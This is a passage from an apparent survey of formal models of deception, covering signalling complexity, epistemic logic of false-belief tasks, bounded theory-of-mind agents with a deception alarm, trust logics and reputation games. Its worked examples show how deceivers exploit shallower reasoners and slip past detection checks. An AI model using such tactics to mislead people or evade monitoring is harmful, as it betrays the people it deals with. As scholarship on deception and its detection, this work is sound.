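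Choosing what to tell the players is another problem. Rubinstein (2015), in *Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!*, studied a game in which Alice's gains are Bob's losses. Chance picks the payoffs from a prior that everyone knows. A third person, Sam, sees the payoffs and sends a public signal according to a scheme he announced in advance. Alice and Bob update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and play an equilibrium. Sam wants the scheme that gives Alice the highest average payoff.

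According to Rubinstein's main theorem, getting within a small fixed amount of the best scheme takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n). If n is 1,000, that is about 10^30 steps, compared with 10^9 for n³. An algorithm by Cheng and colleagues already ran in quasi-polynomial time, so the theorem appeared to settle how much time the problem requires.

However, the proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which solving a standard logic puzzle called 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the same month. The algorithm by Cheng and colleagues still works, but Rubinstein's theorem no longer rules out a faster one. Bhaskar and colleagues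 had independently derived a similar bound by assuming it is hard to find a large group of mutually connected points hidden in a random network. Rubinstein considered that assumption less believable than the Exponential Time Hypothesis because it requires typical cases to be hard, not just the worst ones, but the refutation does not by itself overturn it.

Rubinstein's other results do not depend on the hypothesis. One is that getting within a certain percentage of the best honest scheme is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P equals NP, which is still an open question.

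The other result is about lying. Rubinstein's example is a mechanic who inspects a used car for a buyer but secretly favours the seller. He promises to report any problem he finds in an hour's inspection, but his real scheme is to report that every car is in excellent condition. The buyer interprets the report as if the mechanic had kept his promise. Sam must now choose two schemes, one to announce and one to follow. Rubinstein proved that when Alice's payoffs are between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard even to find a pair of schemes that comes remotely close to the best.

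In the proof, Bob has a safe option and several risky ones. In by far the most likely case, Alice wins if Bob takes a risk. He takes one only if Sam's signal convinces him that he is in a rare case where the risk is worth taking. Sam can always send a signal that belongs to the rare case, but his announced scheme has to make that signal convincing, and designing such a scheme requires solving an NP-hard puzzle. Sam can fool Bob almost every time if the puzzle has a solution, but Bob always chooses the safe option if the puzzle is far enough from having one.

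Finding the defender's best strategy in the Cyber Deception Game, which models deception in computer networks, is also hard. Schlenker and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard against both the powerful attacker and the naive one. They gave two methods for the powerful attacker, an exact one and a faster approximate one that worked well in their experiments.

### Whether leaving out knowledge is what saves effort

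Planning a deception is undecidable in the logic and only NP-hard in the network game, but this supports Sarkadi less than it first seems to. The network game has a finite list of disguises and a single round, while an epistemic plan can be of any length. If the logician also limits the plan's length, the problem becomes decidable with all the nested beliefs still in it, because a computer can try every possible plan and check each one with polynomial memory.

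That version may still be harder than the network game, since many researchers expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder than NP-complete ones. The extra difficulty comes from events that some agents cannot fully observe, such as private communication, and not from belief itself. Public announcements also change nested beliefs, yet model checking with them takes polynomial time.

The Cyber Deception Game is a more direct test because it has versions with and without an attacker who understands the deception. The problem remains NP-hard when the attacker doesn't understand it, though NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and this version could still be easier on typical networks. Rubinstein's results also suggest that a naive victim doesn't make the problem easy. Players in the lying problem believe whatever Sam promises, yet finding a good scheme is harder than in the honest problem, where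 they are right to believe him. This comparison is weaker evidence because a liar also has to design two schemes instead of one.

Deceptive path planning best supports Sarkadi's view. The rival's formula does not depend on the driver's strategy, so the driver can treat the rival's predictions as fixed inputs and look for the best route. If the rival allowed for deception, his predictions would depend on which routes a deceptive driver would choose, and the planner would have to solve for both at once. Leaving out the rival's beliefs about the driver therefore turns a game into a problem for a single decision-maker. It is unclear how much time this saves. Masters and Sardina found a formula that takes less than half the time of an earlier one, but both formulas assume an unsuspicious rival, so comparing them does not measure this saving.

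In the mechanic's cheap-talk game, the buyer's beliefs change with every message and she knows exactly what motivates him. The game is still easy to solve because the amount of work is a single number, every value is equally likely and the payoffs are quadratic. Restrictions like these are the main reason payoff models are easier to solve, and similar ones, such as keeping plans short or conversations public, make logical models easier too.

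## Theory of mind in logics and in games

The rival dealer in the path-planning example never asks himself why the driver took a detour. Sarkadi sees a comparable gap in logical models, which he says cannot represent theory of mind. Whether he is right depends on which ability he means, because researchers use the phrase for at least three:

- holding beliefs about beliefs, as when the seller believes that the buyer believes the car is safe
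- predicting what someone will infer, as when he works out what she will conclude from his remark about the school run
- doing these things with limited depth and uncertain information, as when he thinks she probably takes salesmen at their word and does not consider what she thinks of him

Logicians can write a belief about a belief as B_s B_b p. Deriving such a belief from a story, as psychologists ask children to do, is a harder test.

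### Sally, Anne and the marble

In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The child taking the test has to say where Sally believes the marble is. Children under four generally say it is in the box, where it really is. A child who passes believes both that the marble is not in the basket (B_child ¬basket) and that Sally believes it is (B_child B_Sally basket).

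Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing* (2018), models the story in dynamic epistemic logic, which van Ditmarsch also uses for lies:

1. Sally puts the marble in the basket. The model has one world, where the marble is in the basket, and both agents' arrows lead back to it.
2. Sally leaves. The model records that she is out of the room, and nobody's beliefs about the marble change.
3. Anne moves the marble. Bolander represents this as two possible events with arrows of their own. In the real event, the marble goes into the box. In the other, nothing happens. Anne's arrow from the real event leads back to it, while Sally's leads to the event in which nothing happens.
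4. Pairing the old world with each event gives two new worlds. The marble is in the box in the actual world and in the basket in the other. An agent has an arrow between two new worlds if she had one between the old worlds and has one between the events. From the actual world, Anne's arrow therefore leads back to it, and Sally's leads to the world where the marble is in the basket.
5. Sally returns, which changes only the record of where she is.

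In the actual world, Sally now wrongly believes that the marble is in the basket. Following Anne's arrow and then Sally's shows that Anne is aware of the mistake. If Anne had sent Sally out of the room to cause this mistake, she would have deceived Sally without saying anything false. Bolander suggests that a planning program could search for tricks like this.

Bolander also points out that this first version gives the wrong result if Sally stays and watches Anne move the marble. The action still leaves her believing that the marble is in the basket, because the modeller has written her ignorance into the action. He fixes this by recording in each world who is watching whom and making the arrows between events depend on it. Sally's arrow then leads to the real event if she is watching Anne, and otherwise to the event in which nothing happens.

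The revised action also handles a harder story. John puts chocolate in a drawer and leaves. He then peeks through the window, without Mary noticing, and sees her move the chocolate to a box. Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is still in the drawer, and John knows that she believes this. Without the conditional arrows, the smallest action that gives this result has three events and already contains the whole pattern of mistaken beliefs, so the modeller would have to work out that pattern before using the logic.

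Buckingham and colleagues (2024) have since solved this kind of task in an action language, a notation for describing what actions do. Dissing and Bolander (2020), in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, gave a humanoid robot a reasoning system based on that logic. The robot passes a fairly general class of false-belief tasks involving people and can offer them information they need.

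### Predicting what someone will infer

Bolander's framework does not cover untruthful announcements, which occur in several other false-belief tasks. But the update for lies described earlier already lets the seller predict what his lie will do. Because he knows that the car is unsafe and that his lie would make the buyer believe p, the following formula is true before he speaks:

B_s [¡_s p] B_b p

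In words, he believes that if he lies that the car is safe, she will believe it is.

A logician can also model Sarkadi's example of a seller who deceives by telling the truth. Suppose the buyer is sure that the seller always lies. She then keeps only her arrows to worlds where he believes the opposite of what he says. When he says "it's unsafe", she concludes that the car is safe. If he knows how she interprets him, he can predict this.

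The modeller chooses how the buyer interprets the seller, as with van Ditmarsch's three kinds of hearer, whereas a real buyer might work this out by asking what the seller has to gain. Bolander also leaves out such reasoning. He notes that if Sally knew Anne wanted the marble, she might suspect that Anne had moved it, but neither the standard task nor his model includes Anne's goals.

### Reasoners without limits

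Agents in possible-worlds models also reason unrealistically well. An agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it considers possible, and anything that follows from those truths is true in those worlds too. The agent therefore believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, a property called logical omniscience.

Because its agents are logically omniscient, the logic cannot represent some ordinary ways of deceiving people. Suppose the seller hands the buyer a 60-page service history. Page 12 gives the part number of the brakes, and page 47 lists that number among parts the manufacturer has recalled. A real buyer might believe both pages and never connect them, and the seller may be counting on this. In the logic, she believes that the brakes are under recall as soon as she believes both pages.

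The depth of beliefs is also unlimited. The final model of the chocolate story determines what John believes that Mary believes that John believes, and so on without end. People usually stop much sooner. *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game* (Top, de Weerd and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with 24 possible actions in which one player signals what he will do and may then do something else. Cooperating was faster and earned points more efficiently, but players still lied and played uncooperatively in most rounds. When trying to outdo each other, they tended to use at most second-order theory of mind, which means reasoning about what the other player thinks they think.

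Because of such idealisations, *Towards a Logical Formalisation of Theory of Mind* questions whether epistemic logic can model how real agents think about other minds. It proposes a logic closer to the findings of cognitive science and applies it to the same false-belief tasks.

### Building minds level by level

Some game modellers build a limited depth of reasoning into their agents. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) uses the interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005. An ordinary POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes one agent who cannot see the state of the world directly. She assigns a probability to each possible state, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as she makes observations, and chooses actions for their expected long-run reward.

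In the interactive version, she is also uncertain about another agent. His type, θ, combines his beliefs with traits such as his preferences, as Harsanyi's types do, but the nesting of beliefs stops at a fixed level. A level-0 agent does not model anyone. A level-1 agent assigns a probability to each level-0 type she might be facing, a level-2 agent does the same for level-1 types, and so on. (Alon and colleagues start at −1, so their numbers are one lower than these.) When a level-k agent sees the other agent do something, she multiplies her probability for each type at level k − 1 by the chance that this type would have done it, then rescales the results to add up to one. She also tracks how her own actions change his beliefs.

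A version of the car sale shows how a level-2 sender can exploit a level-1 receiver. The buyer considers two kinds of level-0 seller, neither of whom thinks about what she believes. A plain speaker reports every fault he knows about. A booster praises whatever he is selling and admits any given fault only one time in ten. She thinks 40 per cent of sellers are plain speakers and half of the cars are safe. As before, she buys if she thinks a car is more than two-thirds likely to be safe.

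The man she is dealing with is a level-2 seller whose car has bad brakes and a broken radio. Before he speaks, he can work out how she would respond to different things he might say:

| What he has said | Her probability that he is a plain speaker | Her probability that the car is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 50% |
| "It's safe" | 26% | 65% |
| "The radio is broken" | 87% | 50% |
| "The radio is broken", then "it's safe" | 78% | 89% |

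If the seller says only that the car is safe, the buyer walks away, so he first admits that the radio is broken. A plain speaker is ten times as likely as a booster to admit this, so she becomes fairly confident that he is a plain speaker. When he then says the car is safe, she buys it. Even if the admission costs him a tenth of his profit, he earns 0.9 of it instead of nothing.

The buyer has applied Bayes' rule correctly, but neither of her hypotheses describes the seller. A level-3 buyer would expect a level-2 seller to mention the radio whatever state the brakes were in, so she would learn nothing about the brakes from the admission.

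### Noticing a deception without understanding it

A level-1 buyer can't solve the problem by adding level-2 sellers to her hypotheses. A level-2 seller has a model of her, so her model of him would have to contain a model of herself. Alon and colleagues trace this limit to the paradox of self-reference and say that all recursive modelling frameworks share it. But Harsanyi's type spaces avoid the hierarchy, because the buyer's and seller's types can refer to each other without either being deeper. The tradeoff is that beliefs in those models nest without end, as they do in the logics.

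Alon, Sarkadi and colleagues argue that a victim can notice that something is wrong without understanding what. They define deception more narrowly than usual. Besides causing a false belief, the deceiver must profit, leave the victim worse off than if she had seen through the trick, and reason at a deeper level than she does.

Their main test is an ultimatum game with 12 rounds. In each round, a sender gets one unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it. If she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The level-1 receiver considers level-0 senders who make random offers and level-0 senders who bargain. Rejecting low offers can make a bargainer raise later ones, but it has no effect on a random sender, so she should accept everything a random sender offers.

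The level-2 sender pretends to be random. He opens with a generous offer, which a bargainer would be very unlikely to make, and then cuts his offers sharply. A random sender is as likely to make low offers as high ones, so the low offers do not change the receiver's belief that he is random. In the simulations, these senders kept 40 to 70 per cent more than the receiver expected, and she went on accepting their offers.

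The ℵ-IPOMDP (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph) gives the receiver an alarm based on two checks. For each kind of sender she can imagine, she simulates 200 series of offers and compares them with the real one:

- She checks whether the real offers are unusually repetitive or unusually varied, by measuring how far a file-compression program can shrink them. A sender who keeps making the same low offer can give himself away like this.
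- She checks whether her total earnings are within the range that the simulations produce.

She permanently rules out any kind of sender that fails either check. Once she has ruled out every kind, she stops using her model of the sender and refuses to cooperate for the rest of the game, even though this costs her money too. The sender knows how the alarm works and that she will carry out the threat, so he has a reason to treat her better.

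With one pair of settings, the alarm reduced the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's by more than 40 per cent. The senders still pretended to be random, but to do so they had to vary their offers and pay her more. The best settings doubled her average earnings from 0.1 to 0.2 per round against a sender willing to keep as little as a tenth of the money. But most settings left her with less than 0.1 when the sender insisted on keeping at least half, although he earned less too.

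The alarm also leads the receiver to punish innocent senders. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, but even with lenient settings the receiver earned only about 0.4. With the strictest settings, the game almost always ended by mistake. Alon and colleagues found no settings that worked best against every sender. They acknowledge that a good enough imitation would escape detection, and that an unexpectedly generous partner could set off the alarm.

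They tested the same idea in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Chance picks one of two sets of payoffs, and only the row player may know which. The numbers are his gains:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Set 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Set 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Set 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose chance picks set 1 and the row player knows this. At level 0, he assumes that his opponent chooses columns at random, so he prefers the top row, which pays 2 on average instead of ⅔. A level-1 opponent infers from that choice that they are playing set 1 and chooses the middle column, which pays the row player nothing. A level-2 row player therefore opens with the bottom row. His opponent infers that they are playing set 2 and chooses the left column, which pays the row player 4.

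A level-3 opponent sees through this and chooses the right column, winning 2 from him each round. He can't model such an opponent, so he attributes her choices to random error. If he has the alarm, he notices that her play is abnormal and switches to the top row, which has the better worst case. He would also have played that row if he were being honest, and both players end up with nothing.

In both games, the alarm works by making deception unprofitable. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (2026) points out that this will probably not deter deceivers who are willing to take a loss to harm their victims.

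### When deeper reasoning pays

A level-3 player beats a level-2 player, who beats a level-1 player, so evolution might favour ever deeper reasoning. In *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), Sarkadi modelled the evolution of societies of deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind. Investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. The result was a cycle in which each side gained from out-reasoning the other, although population size and social learning also affected which strategies dominated.

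In another evolutionary model, *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020), agents with higher cognitive levels can also deceive those below them. A successful deceiver can make a victim expect any action, even one that nobody in the population ever takes. This is a much stronger assumption than the interactive POMDP makes, where the victim keeps applying Bayes' rule and the deceiver has to act consistently with one of the victim's hypotheses.

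Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games* disputes the idea of an arms race, because agents who reason too deeply can harm themselves. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, Schulz and colleagues (2023) found that buyers learned to disguise their preferences and sellers learned to reinterpret or ignore the buyers' signals. Such scepticism is useful against a schemer, but an agent who expects schemes may also see intentions in random behaviour. *Between prudence and paranoia* reports that overly sophisticated agents in the repeated ultimatum game lose both trust and money.

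Limited depth of reasoning can also evolve. In *Evolution of a Theory of Mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) simulated a population playing the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or continue it in the hope of a larger gain. Strategies with bounded reasoning flourished, provided that agents sometimes made reasoning mistakes and the temptation to wait was strong enough.

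De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, measured how much agents benefit from each additional order of reasoning. Their agents played Colored Trails, a game in which players move across a board of coloured tiles by handing in chips of matching colours. Two negotiators each offered to swap chips with a third player, who accepted the better offer or rejected both. Each run consisted of 1,000 practice games followed by one scored game, and the researchers averaged the results over 5,000 runs for negotiators with orders from zero to four.

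When the board and goals stayed fixed, a zero-order negotiator facing another gained 14.8 points from trading, and a first-order negotiator gained 16.8. When the board, chips and goals changed in every game, the zero-order negotiator gained nothing and the first-order negotiator gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning helped further against rivals who also used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning brought no clear improvement in any setting.

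Part of the 22-point gap comes from how the zero-order agents learn. They start by believing that the third player will accept any offer, and they rarely see the same board twice, so they never learn to stop asking for all the chips. An agent that could generalise from one board to another without modelling minds might do better. The experiment also provides little direct evidence about deception, because every player can see everyone's chips and goals.

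### Which ability the charge fits

Sarkadi's criticism is mistaken if theory of mind means holding beliefs about beliefs, but partly right if it means predicting what others will infer. A logician can calculate what a hearer will conclude once the model specifies how she interprets the speaker, but the logics of lying do not derive that interpretation from the speaker's motives.

The charge best fits reasoning with limited depth and uncertain information. The logics of lying that he cites have no probabilities, and their agents keep track of every nested belief and draw every conclusion that follows. Other logics need not share these limits. Bjorndahl and Halpern's language already attaches probabilities to nested beliefs, and a logician can replace the idealised reasoners with more realistic ones.

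Interactive POMDPs represent this kind of reasoning, along with the changing beliefs that Sarkadi says payoff models lack. But the modeller has to specify in advance every kind of opponent an agent can consider. The level-2 sender in the ultimatum game could pass as random only because random senders were among the types the receiver considered.

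## Trust in the speaker

Van Ditmarsch's three kinds of hearer differ in how they treat a statement that contradicts their beliefs, but not in how they treat different speakers. A buyer who hears "it's safe" from a used-car salesman has to decide how far to believe him before she concludes anything about the brakes. Logicians, economists and designers of software agents have all modelled this decision. They mostly agree about how a hearer responds to a speaker she trusts, but disagree about whether a hearer who distrusts the speaker ignores the statement, gives it less weight or believes the opposite.

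### Logics with a trust operator

*Belief, information acquisition, and trust in multi-agent systems* (2003), by Churn-Jung Liau, adds an operator for trust to the logic of belief. Let T_bs p mean "the buyer trusts the seller's judgement about p". In the notation used so far, the central axiom is:

(B_b C_sb p ∧ T_bs p) → B_b p

If the buyer believes the seller has told her the car is safe, and she trusts him about that, she believes the car is safe. Her trust applies to individual statements, so she can trust him about the mileage but not about the brakes. She can also trust him about each of twenty statements in a brochure without trusting him about all twenty together.

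The axiom has no counterpart for distrust. If the hearer doesn't trust the speaker about p, nothing follows from his telling her p, and she keeps whatever opinion she had.

Leturc and Bonnet's *A Normal Modal Logic for Trust in the Sincerity* separates trust that a speaker says what they think from trust in their judgement, whereas Liau's operator concerns reliability. If a seller says a car is safe, a buyer who trusts only his sincerity can conclude that he believes it is safe (B_b B_s p), but she must also trust his knowledge of cars to conclude that it is safe. If she trusts only his knowledge, as she might with an expert crook, she can't conclude from his statement that he believes the car is safe.

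Herzig, Lorini, Hübner and Vercouter define trust in terms of other attitudes, drawing on Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory that to trust someone is to expect them to do something that serves one's own goal. The buyer trusts the seller to warn her of faults if she wants to know about them and believes that he can tell her, that he intends to, and that she will know about them once he has. On this definition, her trust can be misplaced because he is ignorant, unwilling or too vague to be of use. Nygren (2015) used logics of Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory to model an internet forum and concluded that formal reasoning about trust needs an accurate treatment of time, particularly of how time and goals interact.

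In Richard Booth and Aaron Hunter's model, the listener applies trust before she revises her beliefs. Suppose the buyer thinks the seller can tell sound bodywork from rusty bodywork but knows nothing about engines. Her trust in him is a partition of the possible states, much like the ones Aumann used for knowledge, and states that differ only in the engine share a cell. When he says "the bodywork is sound and the engine is good", she replaces his statement with the strongest one that is true throughout every cell containing a state where his statement is true. That is "the bodywork is sound". She revises her beliefs with this weaker statement, so here too the part she distrusts has no effect.

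Trust in these three accounts is all or nothing, but logicians have since extended Liau's logic so that trust and belief both come in degrees. How much a message changes the hearer's beliefs then depends on how much she trusts its source. The extended logic can represent, for example, that the buyer trusts the seller less than she trusts her cousin. On the strong reading of Sarkadi's charge, no logic could represent degrees of trust, and this extension shows that one can. Adding degrees need not make a logic less rigorous, since a related logic, in which agents differ in how much evidence they need before they believe something, has a sound and complete set of axioms.

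In the graded logic, the modeller chooses how much the buyer trusts the seller and which rule turns that degree of trust into a change of belief. Some logicians let trust rise and fall with a source's record, but the speaker in their models still has no reason to protect his record. In *The Game-Theoretic Symbiosis of Trust and AI in Networked Systems*, Ge and Zhu (2024) make a similar criticism of computing in general. They write that models of trust often treat it as something fixed outside the system and then estimated, even though deceivers manipulate it.

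### Reputation in games

A game can represent trust as the probability the receiver assigns to the speaker being honest. She updates this probability by Bayes' rule, and a speaker who knows this can influence it. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. A speaker becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and at some point he may benefit from using that reputation to deceive the receiver.

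Suppose a garage owner buys a car from the same dealer every month and always finds out afterwards whether he told her the truth. She thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that he is honest and never lies. She assumes that a dishonest dealer lies half the time. If h is her probability that he is honest, a true statement raises it to h/(h + ½(1 − h)), and a lie reduces it to zero permanently. Four true statements in a row raise it from 0.2 to 0.33, 0.5, 0.67 and then 0.8, so she sees only a 10 per cent chance that his next statement will be a lie. A dishonest dealer would then do well to lie if the fifth car is a valuable one, such as a vintage Jaguar.

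In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2021) had a sender and a receiver play 20 rounds together, with the fifth round counting five or ten times as much as any other. In most versions, a fifth of the senders were computers that always told the truth. The rest were people who gained when the receiver was wrong, and in the main version receivers knew only that these people lied about half the time overall.

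About a quarter of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth. In the main version's equilibrium, only about 14 per cent would do so, because if more did, receivers would trust a sender less after four true messages. The tactic should also earn senders no more than the alternatives, but it did earn more, since most receivers were not cautious in the fifth round. Ettinger and Jehiel explain the results with a model in which three-quarters of the players ignore how the other side's behaviour depends on earlier events in the game. In that model, a fifth message that follows four true ones is a lie half the time, but a receiver who reasons like the garage owner expects a lie one time in ten.

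A single false statement proves a speaker dishonest only if honest speakers are never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992), by Bénabou and Laroque, extends Sobel's model to speakers whose information is imperfect, such as financial gurus. Dishonest speakers can then manipulate their audience repeatedly without the audience ever becoming certain that they are dishonest. Suppose a speaker's reputation, the probability that they are honest, is 0.4. If honest speakers make false statements one time in ten and dishonest ones half the time, a false statement lowers that reputation to about 0.12, and the speaker can then start to rebuild it.

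Both those models assume that good advisers tell the truth. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) drops this assumption. An adviser receives imperfect information about whether the state is 0 or 1 and reports to a decision maker. A good adviser wants the same decision as the decision maker, while a bad one always wants the decision to be as close to 1 as possible. The decision maker later sees the true state, updates his opinion of the adviser and asks for advice on a new question.

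For the car buyer, the adviser is a mechanic, and a bad mechanic wants her to buy the car whatever its condition. Suppose that 40 per cent of mechanics are good and that their inspections are right nine times in ten. If good mechanics report what they find and bad ones always say "safe", a mechanic who says "not safe" must be good. If a mechanic says "safe", his reputation falls from 0.4 to 0.06 when the car turns out to be unsafe, and to 0.375 when it turns out to be safe. Morris proves that in any informative equilibrium, the message that bad advisers favour lowers an adviser's reputation even when it is correct.

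A good mechanic who wants the buyer to listen next time therefore has a reason to call a safe car unsafe, even though he cares about his reputation only because he wants her to make good decisions later. If future advice matters enough to him, she learns nothing from what he says now. Morris finds that reputation can still help the decision maker on balance, because it restrains bad advisers and helps to identify them. Whether these benefits outweigh the lost information depends on the model's parameters.

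A high probability that the speaker means well does not guarantee a high probability that the statement is true. Leturc and Bonnet distinguish sincerity from reliability, but a third factor, motive, is also needed, and the payoffs determine how motive relates to sincerity.

A receiver can also threaten to withdraw her trust, believing the dealer until she catches him lying and then ignoring him forever. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) points out that this threat is weaker than it looks when he is the only expert available, because after a lie both sides would do better if they agreed to start talking again. If the punishment has to be one they wouldn't agree to abandon, the receiver's payoff always stays some distance below the best she could get by threatening to ignore him forever.

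### A logical agent with numbers attached

*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) combines a logical model with degrees of trust. Its agents use a belief-desire-intention architecture, a common design for software agents. Each agent stores its beliefs as logical statements, including beliefs about what others believe, and picks actions that it expects to satisfy its desires. The team implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for such agents that labels each belief with its source.

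The deceiver, Donald, and his target, Ivan, are a car dealer and a customer in one of the examples, so they can stand in for the seller and the buyer here. Three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the situation:

- trust, the degree to which the buyer trusts what the seller tells her
- communicative skill, which is how well he can read her trust
- confidence, which is how sure he is of his model of her beliefs

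Sarkadi and colleagues take the concepts of trust and skill from interpersonal deception theory, which comes from communication research. The theory also includes cognitive load, the mental effort of keeping a deception going, which they leave for later work.

The buyer asks whether the car is safe. The seller knows that it isn't and wants her to conclude that she should buy it. Three algorithms determine what happens next:

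1. **Simulate ToM.** The seller takes a possible answer, adds it to the beliefs he attributes to her, and checks whether "I should buy it" follows. It follows from "safe" but not from "not safe".
2. **Pars Pro Toto** ("the part for the whole"). For an answer that would work, he estimates his chance of success by multiplying trust, skill and confidence. A reckless seller gives the answer if the result is at least 0.25, and a cautious one if it is at least 0.75. Otherwise he picks at random from the answers that would not lead her to buy. There are only two answers here, so that leaves the truth.
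3. **Totum Ex Parte** ("the whole from the part"). The buyer compares her trust in the seller with a threshold of her own, which is 0.25 if she is credulous and 0.75 if she is sceptical. If her trust reaches the threshold, she believes the answer. If not, she believes the opposite. She then works out whether to buy.

In the run that Sarkadi and colleagues describe in detail, a cautious seller meets a sceptical buyer. Her trust in him is 0.4, and his skill and confidence are both 0.8. He works out that telling her the car is safe would lead her to buy it, and estimates the lie's chance of success as 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.26. This is well below the 0.75 he requires before lying, so he truthfully tells her that the car is not safe. Her trust is also below the 0.75 she requires before believing him, so she decides that he is lying and the car must be safe, and she buys it.

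Sarkadi and colleagues call this "unintended deception" and consider it their most significant result. In their reading, sceptical agents tend to deceive themselves and to help deceivers reach their goals. The deceiver gets what he wanted without any of the drawbacks that deception might have. They conclude that scepticism can be harmful where deception is possible, and that designers of artificial agents should take this into account.

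The model's rules also imply what happens at other levels of trust. With skill and confidence still at 0.8, the outcomes are:

| Trust | Reckless seller, credulous buyer | Reckless seller, sceptical buyer | Cautious seller, credulous buyer | Cautious seller, sceptical buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | Misled by the truth | Misled by the truth | Misled by the truth | Misled by the truth |
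| 0.25 to 0.39 | Not misled | Misled by the truth | Not misled | Misled by the truth |
| 0.39 to 0.75 | Misled by a lie | Not misled | Not misled | Misled by the truth |
| 0.75 and above | Misled by a lie | Misled by a lie | Not misled | Not misled |

Scepticism protects the buyer from a reckless seller when her trust is between 0.39 and 0.75, because he lies and she believes the opposite. A credulous buyer, like a sceptical one, is deceived unintentionally if her trust is low enough. Sarkadi and colleagues report this outcome for credulous buyers but discuss unintended deception only in connection with sceptics. It occurs because, in their model, a hearer who distrusts a statement believes its opposite. In Liau's logic, a buyer with no trust in the seller would learn nothing from him and stay undecided.

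It is doubtful whether the buyer has been deceived. Sarkadi and colleagues define deception by the deceiver's intention, and they say that a false belief counts only if the deceiver reasoned his way to causing it. The cautious seller reasoned his way to telling the truth. However, the outcome fits their separate definition of successful deception, in which the target ends up with a belief that the deceiver wants her to have and thinks is false.

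### Where the numbers come from

Sarkadi and colleagues set the values for trust, skill and confidence by hand. They acknowledge that they give no model for computing these values, because they aim to show how deception works once the values are known. They describe the estimate of success as a conditional probability, but calculate it by multiplying the three values as if they were independent.

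The multiplication is a problem because skill means the ability to read the buyer's trust. A skilled seller who faces a distrustful buyer should realise that she won't believe him and lower his estimate, but in the formula more skill always raises it. The formula also means that a cautious seller whose skill and confidence are both 0.8 never lies, even to a buyer who trusts him completely, because his estimate cannot exceed 0.64.

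The buyer follows a fixed threshold, so at a trust of 0.4 a sceptic will always reject a lie and a credulous buyer will always accept it. The seller's real chance of success is therefore 0 or 1, and 0.26 is not the probability of any event in the model either. Sarkadi and colleagues acknowledge that the buyer's profile can make the seller's estimate inaccurate. When he simulates her mind, he first assumes that she will believe whatever he says, and only then considers her trust.

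A speaker who knows that the hearer will believe the opposite of what he says can mislead her by telling the truth. Sarkadi and colleagues leave this case aside because it needs a higher order of theory of mind than their agents have. The Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* contains a famous example. The strategist Kongming lies in wait for the retreating general Cao Cao on the Huarong Road and has campfires lit there. Cao Cao thinks the smoke is a trick to scare him off the road, so he goes that way and walks into the ambush. Kongming intended this, so it is deception in the ordinary sense.

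The model counts against Sarkadi's later charge, since its agents reason logically about nested beliefs and also have degrees of trust. But the two parts barely interact. A threshold turns the degree of trust into plain belief or disbelief, and the logic uses only that result. Two buyers who are both sceptics, one with trust of 0.74 and the other with trust of 0.1, therefore end up equally convinced that the seller has told them the opposite of the truth.

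### What a Bayesian buyer would believe

The buyer in the detailed run could have treated her trust as a probability. Suppose half of such cars are safe and 40 per cent of sellers are honest, whether or not their cars are safe. All sellers know whether their car is safe, and honest ones tell the truth about it. Out of 100 sellers, 20 are then honest with a safe car, 20 are honest with an unsafe car, 30 are dishonest with a safe car, and 30 are dishonest with an unsafe car.

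Her conclusion should depend on what the dishonest sellers say. If they always say "safe", she will hear "not safe" only from the 20 honest sellers with unsafe cars, so she can be certain that those cars are unsafe. She will hear "safe" from the other 80 sellers, of whom 50 have a safe car, so the probability that a car described as safe is safe is 0.625. Morris's formula gives the same result for a perfectly informed adviser with a reputation of 0.4.

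If dishonest sellers always state the opposite of the truth, she hears "not safe" from 20 honest sellers with unsafe cars and 30 dishonest sellers with safe ones. The car is then safe with probability 0.6, and "not safe" is weak evidence that it is safe. A third possibility is that dishonest sellers are bullshitters who choose their words at random.

| What dishonest sellers do | Probability that the car is safe after "safe" | Probability that the car is safe after "not safe" |
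|---|---|---|
| Always say "safe" | 0.625 | 0 |
| Speak at random | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Always say the opposite of the truth | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The random case comes closest to *A Reputation Game Simulation* (2021), in which simulated agents gossip about one another's honesty. A hearer weights each message by the probability she assigns to its being honest, so messages from known liars count for less, but she does not treat them as evidence for the opposite. She can also watch for blushing, which works much like the detectors in signalling games with evidence. Honest speakers never blush and liars sometimes do, so a blush proves that the message is a lie, while its absence slightly raises the odds of honesty.

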